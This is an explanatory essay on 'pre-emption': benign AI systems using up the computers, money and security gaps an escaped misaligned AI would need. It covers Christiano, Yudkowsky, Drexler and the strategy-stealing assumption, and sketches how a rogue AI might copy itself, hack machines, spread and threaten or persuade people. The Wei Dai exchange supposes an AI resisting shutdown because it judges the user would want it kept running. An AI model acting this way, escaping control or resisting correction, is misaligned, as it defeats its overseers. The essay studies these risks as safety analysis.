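# Whether benign AI systems can pre-empt the resources a misaligned AI would exploit

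## The claim and the terms it uses

An AI system that escaped from its developers would start with very little. To grow, it would need computers to run on, money to pay for more of them, and some protection from the people trying to shut it down. Pre-emption is the proposal that other AI systems which do what people want should use up or remove those resources before an escaped system can reach them. Paul Christiano put it forward in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (June 2022) as one way to get through the period when somebody might build a dangerous AI. Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), was answering Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who had argued that only a single decisive action could protect the world.

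Suppose an AI system copies itself out of a laboratory and onto a rented server. If nobody has prepared for this, it has many resources to exploit. Many computers on the internet run software with known flaws that their owners haven't fixed, and the system can break into them to run more copies of itself. It can earn money online by doing work that employers still pay people to do. Investigators who work at human speed will struggle to track it. Now suppose that other AI systems of roughly the same ability started work a year before the escape. They have patched most of the vulnerable computers, and they do the online work so cheaply that a newcomer earns little from it. Investigators also use AI systems to search for intruders around the clock. The escaped system is just as capable as before, but it has far fewer resources to exploit. Christiano's critics doubt that this much could change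 in a year, or that it would help enough if it did.

A *benign AI* does what its legitimate operators intend; most writers on the subject call it an aligned AI. A *misaligned AI* pursues goals that its developers and operators did not intend, though it may still run on its developer's servers and do its daily work. A *rogue AI* is a misaligned AI that acts outside its developer's control. The unpatched computer and the unfilled job are *unclaimed opportunities*, which are resources or weaknesses that a rogue AI could turn into money, computers or power because nobody has yet taken or fixed them. *Pre-emption* means removing such an opportunity before a rogue AI can use it.

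### Yudkowsky's case for a pivotal act

Christiano wrote partly in response to *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, in which Yudkowsky gave his reasons for expecting AI to kill everyone. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system with at least human ability across most kinds of mental work.) Yudkowsky's argument starts from the claim that a misaligned system above some level of ability kills everybody, so its makers get no second attempt. One of his examples of a system above that level is close to the escaped copy just described. It gets onto the internet without permission and builds something smarter than itself on the computers it can hack.

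He adds a time limit. Suitable chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better methods, so he expects that two years after the leading group could destroy the world, five more groups could do it too. If the leading group chooses to build only weak, safe systems, that won't stop the other five. Yudkowsky concludes that the leader has to use its AI to stop everyone else from building a catastrophic AI. He calls a single decisive action that achieves this a *pivotal act*. His usual example is an AI that burns all the world's GPUs, the chips on which developers train and run AI models. He does not recommend this, but offers it as a slight overestimate of how much power the real act would take.

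Yudkowsky says a weaker system could not stop rival developers. People cannot do so today because the rivals are unwilling to stop and about as strong as they are. An AI that could change this would have to do things its makers could not work out for themselves, and he thinks it would be too powerful for weakness alone to make it safe. Gentler measures, such as using a language model to improve public debate on social media with scientifically literate arguments, would leave a rival laboratory free to destroy the world six months later. The leading developer must therefore run a system capable of killing everyone and align it correctly on the first attempt. He thinks most of the danger lies in this step.

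### Christiano's alternative

Christiano calls the idea of a pivotal act misguided. He writes that benign AI systems can advance alignment research, demonstrate convincingly that misaligned AI is dangerous, and consume the "free energy" that a misaligned AI might have used to grow explosively. Together, these actions can greatly lower the risk even if none of them is decisive.

Alignment research and demonstrations mainly affect whether anyone builds a misaligned AI. Research gives developers a safer way to build, and demonstrations give companies and governments a reason to hold back. Consuming free energy matters if somebody builds a misaligned AI anyway, and here Christiano differs most clearly from Yudkowsky. A pivotal act keeps the dangerous system from existing, while pre-emption accepts that it may exist, and perhaps get out, and tries to leave it too little to grow on. Pre-emption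 therefore gains time, but only for as long as the defenders keep up. Something else, presumably better alignment or an agreement among developers, has to end the dangerous period.

In the discussion under the post, Christiano described how benign systems would consume free energy in practice. They would take the jobs that misaligned ones could have done. This is *occupying*, or pre-empting an opportunity by taking it oneself. They would improve the defences of computers until hacking became very hard, which is *closing*, or removing the opportunity. They would also improve the physical technology of armies and police so that a misaligned AI had no significant advantage. This is *matching*, where the opportunity to attack remains but the defender is strong enough that an attacker gains nothing by it.

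Christiano wrote that, in the worst case, a benign AI could quickly compromise any vulnerable machine that nobody had managed to secure. Occupying machines this way was one of his first examples, and it would presumably keep a rogue AI out, but breaking into other people's computers is a crime in most countries whatever the motive. He also expected benign systems to help negotiate and enforce agreements that restrict destructive technologies, including powerful AI. Such agreements could achieve by consent part of what Yudkowsky wants from a pivotal act.

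Christiano did not argue for the claim at length. He warns that he mostly states the disagreements on his list without argument, and free energy takes up half a sentence in one of more than twenty items. Support for the claim has to come from the neighbouring items, where he describes how he expects AI to develop. He thinks abilities will grow gradually, so that before any AI can overpower humanity with nanotechnology, other systems will either have killed people in more mundane ways or have greatly advanced human research. He also doubts that a system could hide its abilities until it was ready to strike, because developers keep training for impressive results and the training weeds out systems that don't produce them. If he is right, a rogue AI will arrive in a world that already contains many systems nearly as capable as itself, some of which could help defend against it. Yudkowsky expects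 sharp jumps in ability, which may leave the defenders without any comparable system.

Christiano opens the same post with a long list of points on which he agrees with Yudkowsky. He thinks powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity, and that this may well look like an abrupt coup with little opportunity for resistance. If incredibly powerful misaligned systems were already running on a server farm somewhere, he thinks people would have very little chance of keeping meaningful control over their future. Pre-emption therefore has to happen earlier, against systems that are not far ahead of the defenders. He also thinks that states would correctly see a laboratory strong enough for a pivotal act as a threat to their existence, so the choice between gradual protection and a decisive act is partly political.

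### Where "free energy" comes from

In physics, free energy is the part of a system's energy that can do useful work. Yudkowsky had already borrowed the term for profits that nobody has collected in *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), a book about when a person can expect to do better than the rest of society. One of its chapters is titled "An Equilibrium of No Free Energy".

His starting point is the efficient market, in which a trader cannot predict the average direction of the next price change. If traders could predict it, they would trade on the prediction until their buying and selling moved the price enough to remove the profit. Yudkowsky pictures the traders as hungry organisms that eat free energy. In Christiano's version, benign AI systems consume the free energy, which is any resource a rogue AI could live on. One reader of his post gave two practical examples: a misaligned AI can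 make less money when the stock market is more efficient, and it can steal fewer computers when computer security is better.

The metaphor also implies a limit, because a market is efficient only relative to someone's intelligence. Today's share prices may offer no easy profit to an amateur investor but plenty to a superintelligence. Similarly, a year of work by benign systems removes only the openings those systems can find, and a more intelligent rogue AI may find others.

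Yudkowsky also distinguishes a market whose prices are wrong from one that somebody can exploit. If foolish buyers bid up the houses in a town, well-informed investors can see that prices will fall, but they cannot profit from it because there is no practical way to sell a particular house short (to borrow it, sell it, and buy it back later for less). The error therefore persists. This distinction makes pre-emption somewhat easier, because defenders only have to correct the weaknesses that a rogue AI could convert into something it needs.

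By contrast, his example from academic research shows how a valuable opportunity can go unclaimed. Suppose researchers will take on any project that yields two citations per day of work, and grantmakers will fund whatever brings them enough prestige per dollar. A project that would save many lives cheaply but yields neither citations nor prestige then goes undone, although everyone involved is quick to seize an opportunity. Adding a few altruistic researchers does not help much, because they cannot find anyone to fund them. Dangerous opportunities can stay unclaimed for the same reason. If closing one would benefit everybody a little but reward nobody in particular, even a world full of capable and benign AI systems might leave it open.

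### Four conditions

Pre-emption protects people only if benign systems can take or close the opportunity, have permission to do so, act in time, and are in fact benign.

Whether benign AI systems can pre-empt these resources varies by area. The hard cases are *offence-favoured domains*, where attacking takes fewer resources than defending. Biological weapons are the most common example. A hopeful general answer is the *strategy-stealing assumption*, which is that for any strategy a misaligned AI can use to gain influence, humans with similar resources have one that gains about as much. Influence here means *flexible influence*, or resources and power whose holder can decide later what to use them for.

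Permission matters because a benign AI is accountable to its operators, who must obey the law, while a rogue AI is accountable to nobody. Yudkowsky gives an example, meant for another purpose, of how rules leave free energy unexploited. At one point in the 2016 US presidential race, the prediction market PredictIt gave Hillary Clinton a 60% chance of winning, while the larger international market BetFair gave her 80%. Anyone who could bet on her at PredictIt and against her at BetFair would have made a near-certain 25%, before fees and taxes. But PredictIt took 10% of profits and 5% of withdrawals and capped each contract at $850. Yudkowsky calculated that, after income tax as well, he could expect little more than $30, so the gap stayed open. A trader who had a thousand false identities and paid no tax would have made much more.

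Timing depends on *lead time*, the interval between defenders getting a capability and a rogue AI or attacker getting the same one. The year of preparation in the story of the escaped copy was an assumption, and some of Christiano's expectations suggest it may be too long. He thinks the world will probably go from feeling a large impact from AI to being unrecognisable within years, with a real chance that it takes only months. Progress that is gradual in this sense can still leave little time to install software updates, and even less to equip a police force.

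The defenders may not be benign. Christiano remarks that AI systems trying to cause trouble exist only if humans have already failed at significant parts of alignment. He offers this as a reason for hope, since people trying to solve the problem will be there in any case. But a rogue AI is also evidence that similarly built systems may be misaligned. *Correlated failure* means that many AI systems fail in the same way because they share a model, a training method or a developer. If the escaped copy comes from the same model as the systems that spent the year patching computers, those systems may share its goals, and they already have access to the machines.

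## How removing an opportunity is supposed to slow a rogue AI

Each copy of an escaped AI system can earn money or search for computers on which to run more copies, which can then do the same. Removing opportunities makes each round of copying slower or more expensive. If a copy needs a week rather than an hour to find its next computer, investigators also have that week to find the copy.

### Occupying, closing and matching

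Suppose a benign AI takes on an online job such as translating documents, does it well, and charges little more than the cost of running its computers. A rogue AI can still offer translations, but at that price it earns barely more than it spends, so it cannot save up to rent more machines. If it runs on stolen computers, however, it can still profit at the low price because it pays nothing for them. Similarly, while a benign AI rents a server, a rogue AI has to outbid it or look elsewhere for computing power.

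Occupying an opportunity keeps a rogue AI out only while the benign system stays. The job still exists, so a rogue AI can take the work if the operator switches the benign system off or if demand grows faster than benign systems can meet it. Staying is affordable when the benign system earns money, as a translator does, but somebody has to pay for it indefinitely when it earns nothing, such as when it sits on a vulnerable machine just to keep others out.

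Closing an opportunity does not require the benign system to stay present. Once a computer's owner has correctly fixed a flaw, no attacker can use it, even one far more intelligent than whoever wrote the fix. The benign system can move on to the next computer, and the rogue AI has to find a different way in. But the gain is permanent only if no new flaws appear, and new software introduces them.

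Closing an opportunity also fails when nobody installs the fix. In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* (around 2017), Peterson, Miller and Duettmann argue that computer scientists have known most of the techniques for building largely secure systems since the 1960s and 1970s. One is capability-based security, in which a program can use only the files and functions it has been explicitly given access to. But an industry worth trillions of dollars is already built on insecure systems, they say, and hardly anyone will rebuild from scratch. They don't expect a major breach to change this. They think frightened organisations will respond by putting more effort into the methods that failed, because those count as best practice and the better ones look experimental.

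Peterson and colleagues propose growing the secure system inside the insecure one until it can take over. Personal computers displaced mainframes this way, after starting as a complement to them. Building codes take a similar approach to earthquakes by requiring owners to reinforce a building when they renovate it, rather than demolish it at once. Peterson and colleagues listed several software projects attempting such a takeover, none of which was yet widely used. Benign AI could make the rebuilding much cheaper, but waiting for renovations takes years, and a rogue AI may act sooner.

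Under matching, a rogue AI can still attempt fraud, for example, but the investigators work as fast as it does. But if the attacker improves and the defenders do not, the whole opportunity returns, even if no new flaw has appeared.

Keeping level with a rogue AI may also be dangerous. An article in the Foresight Institute's archives says that nuclear weapons produced a stalemate. It argues that arms factories that copy themselves, or that advanced AI runs without people, would instead make a confrontation between rough equals unstable, because each side would feel pressure to start a full-scale build-up before the other did. The article is about rival states, but a rogue AI that expects the defenders to get stronger every month has a similar reason to act early.

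### A simple model of depletion

The following model is purely an illustration. It comes from none of the authors discussed here, and its numbers are invented. Suppose the world contains 1,000 openings of equal value to a rogue AI, and benign systems are able to remove 800 of them by occupying, closing or matching. Let U(t) be the number of removable openings left after t months. If benign systems remove a constant share of whatever remains, then

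U(t) = U(0)·e^(−kt)

where k measures how fast they work. If the removable part halves every month, k is about 0.69, and a rogue AI that arrives after six months finds 1/64 of it, or 1.6%. That is 12 or 13 of the 800 openings.

It also finds the 200 that benign systems could not remove. If f is the fraction of all openings that nobody benign can remove, the share of the original stock left after t months is

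f + (1 − f)·e^(−kt)

With f at 20%, the share after six months is 0.2 + 0.8/64, or about 21%. By the end of the second month, only 200 removable openings are left, the same as the number of unremovable ones. From then on, most of the openings a rogue AI would find are ones the defenders can't remove. Working twice as fast for the six months would only lower the share from 21% to 20%, while finding a way to remove half of the openings counted as unremovable would lower it to 11%. The outcome therefore soon depends mostly on the unremovable openings, which may include some of the most dangerous ones, such as certain routes to biological weapons.

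New openings also keep appearing. Suppose 100 removable ones arrive each month. The stock of removable openings then changes at the rate

dU/dt = a − kU

where a is the monthly inflow. It stops falling when removals equal arrivals, which happens at U = a/k. Here that is 100/0.69, or about 144 openings, and the stock stays there however long the benign systems go on working. Together with the 200 unremovable openings, about 34% of the original number remains.

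| Months of preparation | Everything removable | 20% unremovable | 20% unremovable, 100 new openings a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 25% | 40% | 51% |
| 6 | 1.6% | 21% | 35% |
| 12 | 0.02% | 20% | 34% |

Whether 21% or 35% is low enough depends on how quickly investigators shut down the rogue AI's copies. Suppose that each copy captures one new computer a day when all 1,000 openings are available, that this rate falls in proportion to the openings left, and that investigators shut down a quarter of the running copies every day. If no openings have been removed, the rogue AI gains copies much faster than it loses them. With 21% of the openings left, each copy captures an average of 0.21 computers a day. This is below the 0.25 needed to replace the copies shut down, so the rogue AI dies out even though 210 openings remain. With 35% left, the average is 0.35 and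 the rogue AI grows again. Pre-emption can therefore work without removing every opening, but only if investigators also keep shutting down copies, and a modest inflow of new openings can undo it.

The model treats the openings as equal and independent, which real ones are not. One flaw shared by millions of computers may be worth more to a rogue AI than a hundred obscure ones. Benign systems would presumably remove the most valuable openings first, which helps them, but a rogue AI would go straight for the most valuable ones they had missed. The speed k has to be measured, for instance by tracking how quickly owners fix known software flaws. If some of the new openings cannot be removed, the total will keep rising, rather than settle, for as long as such openings keep arriving.

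### Active shields

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, proposed preparing defences against a physical enemy that could multiply itself. He expected engineers to build "assemblers", molecular machines that could make almost anything, including copies of themselves, from individual atoms. A hostile or badly made assembler could start as a single speck of ordinary elements and multiply until it destroyed all life.

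Drexler thought a ban would fail. Biochemistry leads to nanotechnology in small steps, and computing leads to AI in the same way, so negotiators would find no natural place to stop. Inspectors could not count weapons that were microscopic or, in the case of AI software, intangible. He concluded that people would eventually have to live with dangerous replicators (his word for anything that copies itself) and would need what he called an *active shield*. This is an automated defence that seeks out and fights replicators, much as white blood cells fight bacteria. He contrasted it with a fixed wall, which an organised attacker will sooner or later get through.

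To support the idea, Drexler points out that cells cut up invading viruses, immune systems kill bacteria, and police forces restrain criminals. In each case the attacker and defender are similar kinds of system, so the attacker has no obvious advantage, while the defender has prepared positions, local knowledge, stockpiled resources and allies. Drexler concedes that such defences have often failed, and infers only that defence is possible. That inference is sound, but pre-emption requires a stronger one. A species can survive even if immune systems fail in many individual animals, whereas a shield around the whole planet might not survive its first defeat.

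He also expected the danger to arrive before the defence, because dangerous replicators would be far simpler to design than systems that could stop them, just as a bacterium is far simpler than an immune system. To cover the gap, he proposed assemblers that could make only a fixed list of products, sealed laboratories the size of a thumb that would destroy their contents if anyone broke in, and secrecy about how engineers had built the first machines. Designers would use the laboratories to develop threats and shields against each other. Automated engineering would speed up the work, and if it ran a million times faster than human engineers, one year would give the defenders the equivalent of a million years of progress.

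All of this requires whoever develops assemblers first, Drexler's "leading force", to be well ahead. He did not trust a balance of power. Countries had been able to lag several years behind in technology and still keep a rough military balance, but he thought that with swift replicators or advanced AI, a lag of one day could be fatal. Even an exact balance might not hold, because either side could remove the threat by striking first. If the outcome of an arms race was in doubt, Drexler expected the leader to use its strength to keep any opponent from catching up. The shields would then face only what an attacker could gather in secret. His 1986 plan therefore contains something close to Yudkowsky's pivotal act, followed by the shields, whereas Christiano hopes that many benign systems can provide protection without anyone dominating the rest.

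Peterson and colleagues later described a version with no central commander. Many automated systems would monitor the world and one another, and would act physically against any system that malfunctioned. People would see the information collected only if it met criteria agreed in advance. Designers would publish the plans, and all parties would switch the system on at the same time. Unlike Drexler's version, this one doesn't depend on a trustworthy leader, but it requires rival powers to agree on the design and the underlying computers to be secure already.

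Drexler later revised his view of the physical threat. In *Engines of Creation 2.0* (2006), he wrote that nobody needs to build tiny self-replicating machines, because desktop-sized factories would be simpler and more efficient. That made an accidental plague of replicators less likely. The case for preparing against a deliberate attacker does not depend on such replicators, and Drexler returned to it in 2019 with AI as the threat.

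### Capability and advantage

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, Drexler describes advanced AI as a large collection of services, including AI research, that each do a limited task such as translating a text or designing an engine. He argues that developers will be able to build superintelligent-level services before anyone builds a superintelligent *agent*, a single system that pursues its own goals in the world. If so, people can use the services to prepare for the agents. He argues that a well-prepared world need not be vulnerable to takeover by superintelligent agents, even those that do not share human values.

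The preparation has four parts:

- AI systems compete to design attacks and defences. The simulations favour the attacker in kind, while the defence receives much larger resources, so that a design which wins has a wide margin of safety.
- Defenders build and deploy the winning systems before any dangerous agent appears.
- Surveillance then keeps track of physical resources, in enough detail to put an upper limit on what any untrusted actor could do.
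- Security forces use that limit to stop threats early, with milder restrictions where better design allows them.

Most of this is matching with a very large surplus. The design competition would also reveal openings to close, and Drexler notes that some practical operating systems already come with mathematical proofs of security. But such proofs help only at the level of the operating system, and Peterson and colleagues point out that attackers can also go through hardware, firmware or users.

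The argument rests on the difference between having a capability and having an advantage over others. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists "superpowers" that a superintelligent system might have, among them hacking, social manipulation, strategic planning and technology development. Drexler points out that, by Bostrom's definition, a system has a superpower only if its ability in that area substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilisation, so at most one system can have a given superpower at any time. Drexler uses the word "supercapability" for an ability that is enormous by present standards. Any superintelligent system will have supercapabilities, but whether it has a superpower depends on what others can do when it arrives.

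An AI system that can find a flaw in almost any program written today has a supercapability. If it is the only such system, it also has a superpower, because it can break into computers everywhere. If software owners have already spent a year using equally good systems to find and fix their own flaws, it has the same ability but can break into far fewer computers. As Drexler writes, "In a prepared world, mere superintelligence would not confer superpowers." Pre-emption could therefore work even against an AI that nobody has managed to weaken or control.

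We cannot tell from the distinction which of the two situations will arise. Drexler accepts that applying AI to AI research could quickly put the leading developer far ahead of the next one, and that the leader might then gain a decisive advantage. If the leader's system is misaligned, it has superpowers and the preparation comes too late. Preparation also comes too late if developers build capable agents as early as capable services, because the defenders then lose the head start the plan depends on. Equal ability also gives defenders little protection in domains that favour offence.

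Drexler says explicitly that he is offering a sketch. He sets aside what people would want and perceive during the transition, and assumes that no one opposes the preparation. He leaves open how powerful states would come to accept worldwide surveillance and enforcement, and what laws would govern the security services that carried them out. He also assumes that a civilisation with superintelligent-level services could put enormous resources into its own defence. The defenders would then win largely by using more resources than the attacker, which requires most of the world's AI systems and computing power to be on their side.

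## The majority argument and the strategy-stealing assumption

Suppose benign systems hold 99% of the world's computers and money, and a misaligned AI holds 1%. The misaligned AI stays small only if it cannot get more out of each computer or dollar than everyone else does. The main argument against such an advantage is that whatever the misaligned AI can do with its share, somebody on the other side can do with an equal share. This is called the strategy-stealing assumption, after a proof about board games.

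### Strategy-stealing in board games

In the 1940s the mathematician John Nash showed that the first player can always win at hex, a game in which two players take turns placing stones and try to connect opposite sides of a board. Suppose the second player had a strategy that always won. The first player could then place a stone anywhere, ignore it, and follow that strategy as if going second. If the strategy required the cell under the ignored stone, the first player could place a stone somewhere else and ignore that one instead. An extra stone never does harm in hex, so the first player would win too. The players cannot both win, so the second player has no such strategy. Hex also cannot end in a draw, so the first player must have a winning strategy.

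The proof shows that a winning strategy exists but not what it is, and it doesn't involve copying an opponent's moves. Finding the strategy may be impractical. In 2019, Greg Bodwin and Ofer Grossman proved that, in two families of games where the argument applies, finding a winning strategy belongs to a class of problems with no known efficient method.

The proof also requires that both players have the same moves available with the same results. Modern Go doesn't meet this condition, because the second player usually gets compensation points. An extra move must also never hurt, which rules out chess, because in some positions a player would rather pass than move.

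### Taylor's 99 groups

In *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*, AI alignment researcher Jessica Taylor proved a related result for games with many players. In a unit-sum game, every player chooses an action, and the rules divide a total of 1 among the players, with nobody getting less than zero. The division may also depend on a fact about the world that the players don't know. The game is symmetric if the rules treat all players alike, so that if two players swap actions, they also swap shares. Players can form coalitions that choose their actions together.

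For example, suppose there are 1,000 players, of which a misaligned AI controls 10 and benign systems control 990. The misaligned AI chooses its ten actions using some policy, which may be partly random. The benign players split into 99 groups of ten, and each group independently chooses its actions using the same policy. By symmetry, each of the 100 groups can expect 1/100 of the total, whatever the unknown fact turns out to be, so the benign groups together expect 99%.

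Taylor proved that a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players, where k is any whole number above 1, can expect at least (k − 1)/k of the total if it knows the other coalitions' policies. The guarantee rises in steps, so a coalition with 60% of the players, which is more than 1/2 but less than 2/3, is guaranteed only half of the total.

A reader pointed out under Taylor's post that no better guarantee is possible. A game from the follow-up discussion shows why. Five players each choose red or blue. Everyone who chose the more common colour pays $1, and the others split the money equally. Two of the players form a coalition and choose one red and one blue. The other three can do no better than to split too, say into two blues and one red. The three blues then pay $1 each and the two reds collect $1.50 each, so the coalition of two gains 50 cents and the coalition of three loses the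 same amount. The larger coalition's red and one of its blues together do as well as the smaller coalition, but its extra blue loses $1. If we rescale the payoffs to make a unit-sum game, 60% of the players get 50% of the total.

The leftover players matter little when the majority is large. A coalition with 98.5% of the players can still count on 65/66 of the total, or 98.48%. A minority has no comparable protection. In another of Taylor's examples, only players who choose the most popular action get anything. A majority coalition can pick one of a thousand actions at random and have all its members take it. Outsiders have one chance in a thousand of guessing the action, so together they expect at most 0.1% of the total. If benign systems became the minority, they could not count on keeping a proportional share.

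The 99 groups do not need to share secrets. This makes the result more realistic if, as Taylor thinks, a small coalition can spy on a large one more easily than the reverse. She is less confident that the majority could copy the minority's policy. In the real world, the best way to gain resources depends on an agent's circumstances. For example, buying a cheap warehouse is useful only to the agent next door. The majority would therefore have to copy the misaligned AI's method for turning its circumstances into a plan, and Taylor says it isn't obvious how to extract that method from another agent's behaviour.

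The theorem also assumes that the shares always add up to 1, so no player can destroy part of the total or threaten to do so.

### Flexible influence

Christiano applied Taylor's reasoning to AI in 2019, three years before his remark about free energy. His strategy-stealing assumption is that humans with benign AI systems can gain about as much flexible influence as a misaligned AI with similar resources.

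The influence has to be flexible because people do not yet know what they want in the long run. An AI that wants only paperclips can start building paperclip factories at once, while people would rather hold money, land and computers until they decide. Christiano hopes that a good plan for achieving almost any long-term goal starts with gathering such resources, so people can follow the same plan and decide later how to use them. In the simplest case, he writes, the benign AI does exactly what the misaligned one would have done, except that the money goes into a different bank account.

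Some strategies give influence to allies rather than to oneself, such as preferring to work with people who share one's values. A majority can copy these strategies from a minority, but not vice versa, because a minority has fewer potential allies. Other strategies don't involve resources at all. For example, someone might exploit a parliament's obscure rules in a way that favours one set of values, and the other side might have to set up a different parliament to get the same benefit.

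If the assumption holds, a rogue AI that arrives among equally capable benign systems gets no more than its proportional share of the unclaimed opportunities. It may find a profitable business or a cheap source of electricity, but the benign systems have far more money and computers, so they will find and occupy far more of these opportunities across the economy. Christiano also notes that a majority doesn't have to rely on copying a minority's strategies, because it can also stop the minority from doing something harmful. In that respect, the assumption understates the majority's advantage.

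### Where the symmetry fails

Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could be false and considers the difficulty of alignment the most important. If developers can build intelligent systems but cannot make them benign, "build a very intelligent AI" is a good strategy for someone who wants paperclips but useless to anyone who wants something else. The assumption could also fail, to a lesser degree, if developers can make a system safe only by having people check its decisions or by limiting what it can do, because a misaligned system without those restrictions would get more from the same computers.

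Some values are also harder to serve than others. Misaligned AIs may have goals they can write down precisely, which would let them merge their interests into one explicit compromise and work as a single efficient coalition. Humans with 99% of the resources may fail to form 99 equally efficient coalitions if they cannot agree on what they want. Institutions raise a similar problem, because a large organisation may run best when it pursues short-term targets that nobody really cares about. Christiano thinks people already have reasonable ways to cooperate while keeping their options open, and he expects institutions to remain weaker than the people in them for some time. He also lists changes in values between generations, but these worry him less because people have some reason to trust their descendants' judgement.

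Threats and destruction are harder to answer. A benign AI usually needs its human operators alive, both because they want to live and because it relies on them to work out what they want. A misaligned AI can release a plague or ruin the ecosystems people depend on, or threaten to, and people have no equivalent attack or threat to use in return. Christiano notes that machines depend on complicated infrastructure, so they may be vulnerable too. In one of his examples, agents with 1% of the world's influence threaten to destroy everything unless they get half, and the agents with the other 99% can't copy the threat. He is unsure how serious this is but can imagine it being a big deal. An agent that doesn't mind the world being destroyed can also take profitable risks that others won't. Christiano worries less about this because he thinks an accident is less likely to kill everyone than a deliberate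 attempt is.

Persuasion gives a misaligned AI another way to weaken its opponents. If a benign AI does whatever its user wants, an attacker can redirect it by changing what the user wants. People could protect themselves by talking to others only under controlled conditions, but Christiano expects many to find this too great a sacrifice. Some values may also be easier to spread than others. He imagines that a simple ideology, such as maximising the complexity of the universe, wins more converts than a subtle set of human values would. Its supporters could then increase their numbers through persuasion in a way that people with subtler values could not.

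Many people will spend most of their money and effort on living well now rather than on gaining future influence, while a misaligned AI may invest everything in the future. Christiano suggests that if the AI holds 1% of resources and uses all of it, while people use only a tenth of their 99%, the AI could end up with roughly 10% of the influence. He regards this as a one-time advantage, which a majority might reverse by taxing savers. He also expects people's short-term wishes to be mostly compatible with defending themselves. The last item on his list is the possibility that civilisations like ours exist in simulations, which he thinks does not obviously break the assumption.

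Suppose a misaligned AI holds 1 of the world's 100 units of resources and everyone else holds the other 99. The AI finds a way to multiply its holdings tenfold that no one else can use, perhaps because it is illegal. It now holds 10 units out of 109, or about 9%. Its share is the same in Christiano's case where people use only a tenth of their resources, so that the AI has 1 unit in use against their 9.9. If the AI can use the method a second time, it holds 100 units out of 199, just over half. A third use gives it 1,000 out of 1,099, or 91%. Starting with 99% of resources therefore protects well against an exclusive advantage that works once, but very little against one that can be repeated. Benign systems that cannot use such a method themselves may still be able to block it, and in this example blocking it after the first use keeps the AI at 9%.

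Christiano concludes that the assumption is not really true but is a good enough approximation to work with, and that researchers can study its failures one at a time. Several readers found his list of failures more convincing than his conclusion. One wrote that it had persuaded him the assumption was mostly false, because the misaligned side would have more influence than its share of resources suggests, even in near-ideal conditions. Another agreed that humans who had solved alignment, held 99% of resources and weren't fighting among themselves would probably keep their share, but wondered how they would reach that position. This reader worried about cases in which developers deploy their systems without solving alignment, so that misaligned AIs hold most of the resources from the start.

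The readers' doubts are strongest when the strategy-stealing assumption is applied to the long-run future, where even a small repeated advantage adds up. Pre-emption needs only a weaker version of the assumption, because it only has to gain time. Over months or years, slow changes such as the drift of values between generations hardly matter, but threats, persuasion and the burden of aligning AI systems still do.

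### The exchange with Wei Dai

Wei Dai, a frequent critic of Christiano's proposals, thought the list omitted a failure that followed from Christiano's plan for alignment. Christiano wants AI systems to be *corrigible*, which roughly means that they keep their users informed and let people correct them or turn them off. Such a system would serve its user's short-term preferences, such as making money or staying in control, rather than pursue its own theory of what is good for the user over centuries. A misaligned AI, by contrast, can plan as far ahead as its abilities allow.

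Dai argued that a system which respects its user's judgement also inherits the user's mistakes. One common mistake is failing to understand a complicated plan, so the benign AI could not follow a strategy too subtle for its user to appreciate. He compared this to playing chess against a superhuman program. The human can see the opponent getting better positions, but can do nothing about it except hand every decision to another program that plays directly to win, after which the human's preferences about how to play no longer have any effect.

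Christiano replied that Dai had taken "short-term preferences" too narrowly. He meant requests such as making money and ensuring that the user keeps control of it, or acquiring flexible influence in general, rather than an instruction to start a car company because the user has heard that they are profitable. He also meant preferences *on reflection*, which are what the user would want after thinking it through under good conditions. A user who understood that other agents were collecting more useful resources would want the benign AI to collect those too. The AI would not need to see a rival's plan, because it could use the same knowledge and search methods that the rival had used to find that plan.

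This answers the chess example only if the AI can work out what its user would want on reflection. Dai also objected that an AI that is corrigible by Christiano's definition might resist being shut down if it concluded that the user reaching for the off switch would, on reflection, want it to keep running. Dai thought this was very different from the original meaning of corrigibility, in which the system tolerates people's attempts to shut it down. Christiano agreed that whether such a system is corrigible depends on preferences on reflection, and said that developers may want to enforce corrigibility in every case for robustness, even where people would on reflection prefer otherwise.

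The exchange ended without agreement, and the difficulty remains that a benign AI becomes more competitive, but harder for its user to check, as it acts on what it thinks the user would want. How much harder depends on the task. An AI that repairs a known software flaw can explain the repair in a sentence, and its operator can approve it without understanding any broader strategy. If an AI has to outmanoeuvre a rival over several years, through markets and politics, its operator may have to trust it much more.

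### Good AI against bad AI

Simpler forms of the majority argument are older than Christiano's. In a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) distinguished majoritarian strategies for reducing risk from local ones. A majoritarian strategy needs most of a large group, such as voters or countries, to act in a certain way, while a single concentrated effort can carry out a local one. Policing the world with many benign AI systems is majoritarian in this sense, and a pivotal act is local. Yudkowsky also gave a reason to doubt that numbers would help against a far superior AI. He compared such an AI to a different species and quoted the writer Vernor Vinge's question of whether a dog's mind, run very fast for a thousand years, would arrive at any human insight. He thought the comparison left only one defence against a hostile AI, which was not to build it.

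OpenAI's founders were more hopeful. When they announced it as a non-profit research company in December 2015, OpenAI (2015) wrote that AI should be an extension of individual human wills and "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". The copy of the announcement in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) and the passage quoted a day later in MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) have "as is possible safely" instead, so at least some versions limited how widely AI should spread.

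The journalist Steven Levy asked OpenAI's co-chairs, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, whether giving AI to everyone would also empower a "Dr. Evil". Altman answered that most humans are good and already contain the bad ones collectively. He thought it far more likely that many AIs would stop the occasional bad actor than that one AI would be vastly more powerful than everything else. If there were only one powerful AI and it went wrong or fell into the wrong hands, nothing would be left to counteract it. This is a serious reason to want many systems, and the argument applies to Yudkowsky's leading developer as much as to a criminal.

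Scott Alexander quoted the interview in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), on his blog Slate Star Codex, and objected that both sides were discussing who would use a superintelligent AI as if anyone could control it. He proposed replacing Dr. Evil with a race between Dr. Good, who tests a system for as long as safety requires, and Dr. Amoral, who wants only to finish first. Dr. Amoral is faster because he skips the testing. If Dr. Good publishes his results along the way, Dr. Amoral can download them and switch the system on while Dr. Good is still checking it, so the least careful developer sets the pace for everyone.

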